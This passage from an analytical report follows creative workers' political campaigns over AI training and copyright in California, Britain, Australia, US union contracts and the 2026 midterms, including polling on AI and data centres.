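| 18 March 2025 | Assembly privacy committee | Passed 10–3 |
| 6 May 2025 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | Passed 9–1 |
| 12 May 2025 | Full Assembly | Passed 45–16 |
| 9 July 2025 | First Senate hearing | Cancelled at Bauer-Kahan's request |
| 8 June 2026 | Senate privacy committee | Passed 6–2 |
| 23 June 2026 | Senate Judiciary Committee | Passed 12–0 |
| 3 August 2026 | Senate Appropriations Committee | Sent to the suspense file, 7–0 |
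| 13 August 2026 | Senate Appropriations Committee | Held |

The cancelled hearing in 2025 delayed California's A.B. 412 by a year. Mullin (2025), in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, called the delay a significant victory for innovation and the open web.

The Appropriations Committee is supposed to consider what a bill would cost the state. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the committee puts the bill on its suspense file, a list it works through at a single hearing. There the chair announces which bills will go forward, usually without debate or explanation. The committee stops a bill by holding it, so no member has to vote against its contents and the full Senate never considers it. LegiScan records no roll call or reason for the decision on AB 412. The two-year session ended later that month, so the bill's supporters would have to introduce a new one.

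Cost may not have been the real reason. The Judiciary Committee's analysis had marked the bill "Fiscal: No", although the Appropriations Committee can also consider what extra lawsuits would cost the courts. Because the process is secret, it is impossible to say whether lobbying by technology companies was decisive. California's legislature was willing to regulate AI that year. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes a series of bills that it did pass, including one that would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker.

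### Britain's opt-out exception

On 17 December 2024 the British government opened a consultation on copyright and AI. It favoured an exception that would let developers train AI on any work they could lawfully access, unless the rights holder opted out. British law already had an exception for copying texts and data, but only for non-commercial research, so AI companies would have gained a great deal from the change.

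Musicians led the public protest. Paul McCartney and Elton John spoke out against the plan. On 25 February 2025, the day the consultation closed, more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released *Is This What We Want?*, a silent album organised by Ed Newton-Rex. The tracks are recordings of empty studios and performance spaces, and their titles together spell out a demand that the government not legalise "music theft" for the benefit of AI companies.

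The consultation drew more than 11,500 responses. Only 3% of those who answered its main question supported the government's option, and the great majority wanted developers to need a licence in every case. People who answer a copyright consultation are mostly those with copyrights to protect, and campaigners had urged them to take part, so the result is weak evidence of what the general public thinks. But ministers learned from it that their compromise had very little support. OpenAI didn't want it either, and asked for a broad exception instead.

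This opposition became a problem for the government's legislative timetable in the House of Lords. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits there as an independent, attached amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about other matters. The amendments would have made AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they used. On 12 May 2025 peers backed one version by 272 votes to 125.

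The elected House of Commons removed the Lords' disclosure requirement two days later under financial privilege, a rule that allows MPs to reject a Lords amendment because it would cost public money. Peers sent back revised versions several times before giving way in June. A rule about spending also stopped a disclosure requirement in California.

Kidron lost on disclosure, but the final Act required the government to publish a report on copyright and AI, and an economic assessment, within nine months. Ministers therefore had to set out a position by March 2026, and on 18 March they announced that they no longer preferred the opt-out exception.

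The celebrities probably got more credit than they deserved. IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) attributes the fight to McCartney and John in its full headline. But ALCS's *Dame Caroline Dinenage MP* (2026), an interview with the chair of the House of Commons committee that covers culture and media, gives more weight to the range of creators who had raised concerns. The musicians got the issue into the news, and the Lords created a deadline that ministers couldn't avoid.

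Campaigners also won less than they wanted. The government dropped its preference for an exception but has not ruled one out, and it has not introduced any new protection.

Dinenage wrote to the minister for creative industries on 13 October 2026 to ask what had happened since March. She first asked which department was now responsible for AI and copyright, because a government reorganisation had left this unclear. Ministers had planned a summer consultation on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance, and she asked when they now expected it to begin. She also asked about a taskforce on labelling AI content, support for collective licensing, and a review of how creators can control their work online.

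A petition on Parliament's website has had little more success. Edward Phelan's *Protect creators' rights* (2026) asked for a legal duty on developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on, in enough detail for creators to identify their own. It opened on 29 April and had 10,463 signatures by late August. The government has to reply to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures, but Parliament considers them for debate only at 100,000. In its reply of 27 August, the government said it was studying "best practice" on disclosure as part of its review and had not decided whether a legal duty was needed.

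For now, a company that trains AI in Britain for commercial purposes still needs permission to copy protected works. The campaign preserved this requirement, but its practical value is limited because companies can train elsewhere. Getty dropped its training claim in London because of this problem. A disclosure duty on every model sold in Britain might have covered companies that train abroad, but Parliament rejected it.

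### Australia's change of direction

Australia shows how insecure such a win can be. In October 2025 its government ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining, the copying of large collections for computer analysis. *Australia vs. AI* (Manfredi, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised creative workers the "strongest possible protection" against copyright theft.

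Two months later, on 15 September, the independent senator David Pocock released confidential government proposals. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two options. The first would let an AI company that had signed deals with enough rights companies train on any other Australian material that its owner had not protected. Under the second, the company would make deals with collecting societies and similar bodies, which could also grant access to non-members' works. Under both, creators who wanted to opt out would have to "digitally protect" their work.

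The government had a clear economic motive. An OpenAI executive reportedly said that week that the company wasn't ready to discuss training models in Australia unless the two sides could overcome the copyright barriers. Dean Ormston, head of the music licensing body APRA AMCOS, replied that investment conditional on rewriting a country's property law "is not investment".

The opposition, the Greens and groups abroad objected. All 23 members of the Creators' Rights Alliance, a British alliance of creators' groups, signed a letter against the opt-out, according to its *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026). The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an American group that the Concept Art Association had joined in 2023, quoted Albanese's July promise back to him. The News Media Alliance (2026) published a letter in which rightsholders' organisations warned that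 the proposals would destroy the growing market for voluntary licences.

That last argument is more convincing for a record company than for an illustrator whom no AI company will approach. A collective scheme might pay the illustrator something but make it harder to refuse the use of their work.

On 24 November an Australian parliamentary committee recommended making it easier for creators to get paid when AI companies train on their work, with penalties for companies that break the rules. None of the recommendations is law yet (Dynamic Business, *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*). Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, points out that the committee didn't explain how payment would work, and that under a payment scheme companies can train on creators' work as long as they pay. The government was still consulting in early December and expected to publish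 a draft law in early 2027. The protests have not yet blocked the opt-out plan.

### Blocking laws and passing them

For the most part, the movement has been able to stop measures but not pass them. This is partly because legislatures make it easier for any group to block a measure than to pass one. AB 412's supporters won all five votes on its merits, but its opponents needed only one committee to hold it. In Britain, the artists had the advantage of defending existing law. American artists who want to know what a model was trained on are at a disadvantage because they need a new law.

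In 2024 California passed AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material. Artists wanted this general kind of disclosure law, but an illustrator can't learn from a summary whether her own pictures are in the data. Opponents of a newer bill, AB 412, then cited AB 2013 as a reason the newer bill was unnecessary.

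Performers have done better. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, passed in March 2024 with the music industry's support, protects people's voices against unauthorised AI imitation. California passed two SAG-AFTRA-backed laws later that year. One applies to contract clauses that let a digital replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person. Such a clause is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. The other law requires companies to get the estate's permission before using a replica of a dead performer in a film or recording.

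These laws were probably easier to pass because they require much less of AI developers. A studio that wants to copy an actor's voice knows whom to ask, and has to ask only one person rather than clear the rights to billions of files. The laws also don't stop developers from collecting training data. Illustrators can't easily win similar protection, because clients usually recognise their work by its style, which neither copyright nor the new replica laws cover.

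## Whether the grievance is spreading to a wider public

American opinion turned sharply against AI in 2026, mostly over data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run it. How much this helps creative workers depends on whether a political constituency is forming, that is, whether voters rank the issue highly, creative groups work with others towards a shared demand, and the issue decides elections or laws. Creative groups have done best at working with others, chiefly to defend state AI laws against Congress. Voters seem to care much more about their electricity bills than about artists, and creative work played little visible part in November's midterm elections.

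### What voters care about

Poll results on AI depend heavily on the question. Over half of voters in exit polls called data centres a major factor in their vote (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). When AP-NORC surveyed 1,119 adults in October, 35% named AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy and 84% for the cost of living (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). A September poll by Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, found that 16% of Americans named AI as a priority for the president and Congress, up from 7% in December, while 60% named inflation and the cost of living (Boudreau, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, 2026).

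Polls that ask voters to name a single top issue give much lower figures. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that only 3% of voters told NBC in October that AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI ranked last, at 1%, among the things that drove people's votes (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

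Reason argues that the low figures are misleading, because voters mainly worry that data centres will raise electricity prices, and someone angry about a bill may well answer "cost of living". That seems right, but the exit polls probably overstate concern about AI, since a voter can call any number of things a major factor. AI seems to be a secondary issue for a large share of voters and the main issue for very few.

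People can also want AI regulated without basing their vote on it. In a September Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults, 91% said guardrails on AI were important and 86% wanted independent safety standards even if that meant slower progress, according to EconoTimes. Both shares are more than double the 35% in the AP-NORC survey who counted AI among their most important issues.

None of these questions was about artists. Support for their demands is probably broad. A 2024 poll for UK Music, an industry body, found that about four in five British adults wanted the law to stop companies from training AI on an artist's music without permission. But respondents could agree with that without giving anything up, so the result is weak evidence of how they would vote.

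The public's reasons for disliking data centres are also mostly different from the artists' reasons for disliking AI. In the Navigator poll, the top concerns were energy use and utility costs (44%) and water scarcity (38%). *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Paying illustrators for training data would not address these concerns. Many people who dislike AI also use it. Navigator found that 51% viewed it unfavourably, while 55% used it at least once a week.

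### The fight over state AI laws

Creative groups working with allies have had their biggest success in opposing federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Tennessee's musicians had a lot to lose, because the bill threatened the ELVIS Act, their state's new protection against AI imitation of voices.

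Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator for Tennessee, also sponsored the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill against unauthorised AI copies of people's voices and appearance. The country singer Martina McBride had testified for it that May. At the end of June, Blackburn agreed a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main backer in the Senate. The deal would have cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and people's likenesses, provided they didn't burden AI too heavily. Blackburn abandoned it about a day later, saying it could still let technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

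The margin makes the opposition look more united than it was. Once Blackburn had withdrawn, the moratorium's supporters could see they would lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Musicians were not solely responsible for the result, since state attorneys general, Republican governors, child-safety groups and unions had also objected. Musicians probably gave Blackburn a strong reason to resist, though, and her decision mattered a great deal at the end.

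Supporters of pre-emption tried again in late 2025 but failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) says the draft would have frozen state laws on AI development and required the leading developers to undergo audits twice a year. Labour unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. The argument continued in early December, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States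 Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on a debate between a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate.

Performers have more at stake in this fight than illustrators do. Overriding state AI laws would threaten state laws on voices and likenesses, and perhaps disclosure rules like California's. It would not affect the claims in *Andersen*, because copyright is already federal law. A compromise that exempted likeness laws, as Blackburn's short-lived deal did, could satisfy many musicians and actors without helping illustrators.

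Likeness protection is also the creative workers' demand that most easily attracts wider support, because anyone can be the victim of a fake. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the NO FAKES Act on 18 June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). Senator Blackburn presented it as protection for everyone from "artists and songwriters to students and everyday Americans". The same case would be harder to make for the licensing of training data, since most people have no body of work to license.

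### What unions have won

Hollywood's writers and actors have won terms on AI that no legislature has given visual artists. They first won them by striking in 2023, the Writers Guild of America for 148 days and SAG-AFTRA for 118.

The writers' contract doesn't ban AI, but it provides that AI cannot write or rewrite scripts and that AI output does not count as source material. The source material rule protects pay, because writers generally earn less for adapting existing material than for writing an original script. Without it, a studio could generate a draft with AI and pay a writer the lower rate to fix it. Studios must also disclose any AI material they give to writers and cannot force them to use AI tools, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*. The actors won consent and payment rules for digital replicas, which SAG-AFTRA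 described as guardrails "that have never been in place before".

The writers' contract did not settle whether AI could be trained on members' scripts. The Guild only reserved its right to argue that such training was prohibited. Schurman, an academic quoted in an article on the Rutgers University website, overstates the contract in saying that it prevents the use of writers to "train AI".

Both unions signed new four-year contracts in 2026 without striking. WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* says the new writers' agreement preserves all the 2023 protections. It also adds requirements for studios that want to license scripts, or productions based on them, to generative AI systems, according to Screen Daily. Studios must now notify the Guild of such licences. But they rejected a key union demand that writers be paid for this use of their work, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New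 Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026).

The actors focused on synthetic performers, which TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* defines as performers made entirely by generative AI that do not replicate a specific person. Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026) reports that one test in the new contract is whether a synthetic performer brings "significant additional value" to the film. The phrase is vague, so studios and the union will probably argue about it.

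Members approved the deal with 91.42% of the vote, according to SAG-AFTRA's magazine, *Summer 2026* (2026). *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reports that only about 19% of eligible members voted. The deal was widely expected to pass, so the low turnout doesn't show that actors had stopped worrying about AI, but it doesn't suggest they were ready for another strike over it either.

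Most of the movement's demands concern permission or payment for training, but SAG-AFTRA's 2025 contract for advertisements also addresses the replacement of performers directly, by making it less profitable. According to SAG-AFTRA, advertisers cannot use performers' data to train AI without consent, and must pay one and a half times the normal session fee to generate a performance with a digital replica. Other provisions are meant to remove the economic advantage of synthetic performers.

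Freelance illustrators can't get terms like these the same way. American labour law gives employees the right to bargain collectively but excludes independent contractors. Self-employed illustrators who agree on prices or organise a boycott risk breaking competition law. Illustrators also have no equivalent of the studios' bargaining association to negotiate with, since their clients include thousands of publishers, magazines and small businesses. The strikes of 2023 worked because they shut down film and television production, but a client whose illustrator refuses a job can hire another one or use an image generator.

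Union contracts also bind only the employers who sign them, so they cannot stop an AI company that hasn't signed one from scraping a film or a script.

Unions connect creative workers to other workers, and California's labour federation supported AB 412. In Britain, the MP John McDonnell told a June 2026 meeting of freelance journalists in Parliament that they were "not getting very far in terms of firm legislative commitments", according to The Freelance. He asked how their union could build on the AI bill proposed by the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions. But that bill is mainly about how employers use AI to make decisions about their workers, so it would do little for an illustrator with 30 clients and no employer.

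### Artists in wider campaigns

Some well-known artists have joined campaigns that go far beyond copyright. In October 2025 the actors Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Stephen Fry and the musician will.i.am signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at almost everything) until scientists agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports building it. They signed as individuals, so this isn't evidence that creative organisations have adopted the cause.

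In Britain, the children's illustrator Chris Haughton and four colleagues, Simona Ciraolo, Ged Adamson, Benji Davies and Momoko Abe, run a campaign called We Are Better Than This. Its video, voiced by the actor Miriam Margolyes, is meant to recruit "a patchwork of people willing to stand up for creativity and children's futures". The campaign calls for a future in which people and the planet come before big technology companies.

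The illustrators have widened their language much more than their demand. Parents and environmentalists could easily agree with what the campaign says, but it asks supporters to sign Edward Phelan's petition for disclosure of training data, which would do little for children or the climate.

McCoy (2026), in *The Fight Against Big Tech’s AI Takeover Must Continue Past the Midterms*, sees opposition to data centres, surveillance cameras and language models as part of a growing popular struggle against the power of technology companies. He is sympathetic to the movement but says it still has to go beyond opposition and set out a broader vision for society.

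### The November 2026 midterms

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. Democrats also ended long periods of Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that hard-line positions on data centres were part of their platforms.

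Local ballots gave the clearest results. Opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 contests, according to Mills, although Reason reported 39 the day after the election. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers.

The effect on candidates is much harder to judge. CBS News found that most people who opposed data centres voted Democratic. But most Republicans also opposed having a new one in their area, and they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. If the issue had strongly influenced votes, more of them would have voted against their party. Reason adds that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to Republican candidates also turning against data centres, which left Democrats with less to distinguish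 them. President Trump's general unpopularity would also account for much of the result.

Data centres are an easier political target than the copying of art for training data, on which residents get no local vote. "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address," Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac University told EconoTimes. A data centre needs land, power and often local permission, so residents can vote on it directly.

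Fear of losing work came up in the campaign too, and it is much closer to the artists' own concern. Mills reports that Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser to Democratic campaigns, told a panel that younger union members in Michigan worried about what AI would do to the careers they were starting. Some had taken on debt to learn skills that AI might make worthless. But Mamo also said that voters weren't angry about any one thing, and that job losses did not yet have a robust set of policy answers. Creative workers and these voters may share a fear, but they don't yet have a proposal to campaign on together.

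The art press did treat creative work as an election issue. *A Midterm Election Guide for Artists and Arts Workers* (Di Liscia, 2026) listed AI regulation alongside arts funding and censorship. It highlighted Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, who had said that unions protect the dignity of work at a time when AI threatens it. El-Sayed had belonged to both the National Writers Union and the United Auto Workers, which also represents museum staff. Hyperallergic's *Your Midterm Guide to Voting for the Arts* (2026) argued that the policies that help artists most also help the majority. Both guides were written for people who already care about the arts. ArtsVote, a national drive to register these people to vote, used the slogan "Protect Democracy. Show Up for The Arts", which doesn't mention AI.

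### Licensing and the case against a common cause

The movement's demand for payment may divide it from other opponents of AI, such as people campaigning against data centres, who want less AI. A record company that earns money from an AI service wants that service to grow. Universal Music signed Newton-Rex's statement in 2024, but a year later it settled its lawsuit against Udio, an AI music generator, and agreed to license its music for a new service. Warner Music made deals with Udio and its rival Suno the following month.

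Many individual creators might accept a similar bargain. Most of the visual artists in the DACS survey said they would license their work if paid, and many designers already use AI tools. The Writers Guild demands payment for training, which also presupposes that the training will go ahead. If AI companies agreed to pay everyone, much of the movement would have what it asked for, and AI development might not slow down.

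Licensing doesn't protect anyone from being replaced by AI, and on this issue an illustrator has more in common with a worried apprentice in Michigan than with a publisher that has sold its catalogue to an AI company. If licensing deals satisfy the companies that own the rights first, the artists who are still dissatisfied may have more reason to seek allies in other industries, though they would have lost their wealthiest supporters.

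In June 2026 musicians' organisations published an open letter accusing major labels and music publishers of negotiating AI deals behind closed doors, Houghton reports. Some artists with existing contracts had received letters from their labels saying they would be included in AI uses unless they objected, a default similar to the one creative workers had fought the British government over. For new artists, broad AI clauses were a non-negotiable condition of signing.

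Besides consent, the letter demands a clear share of the revenue and the right to refuse without penalty. It doesn't ask anyone to build less AI. Even if the labels agreed to every demand, a musician who refused a deal would still compete with AI music made from the work of those who accepted.
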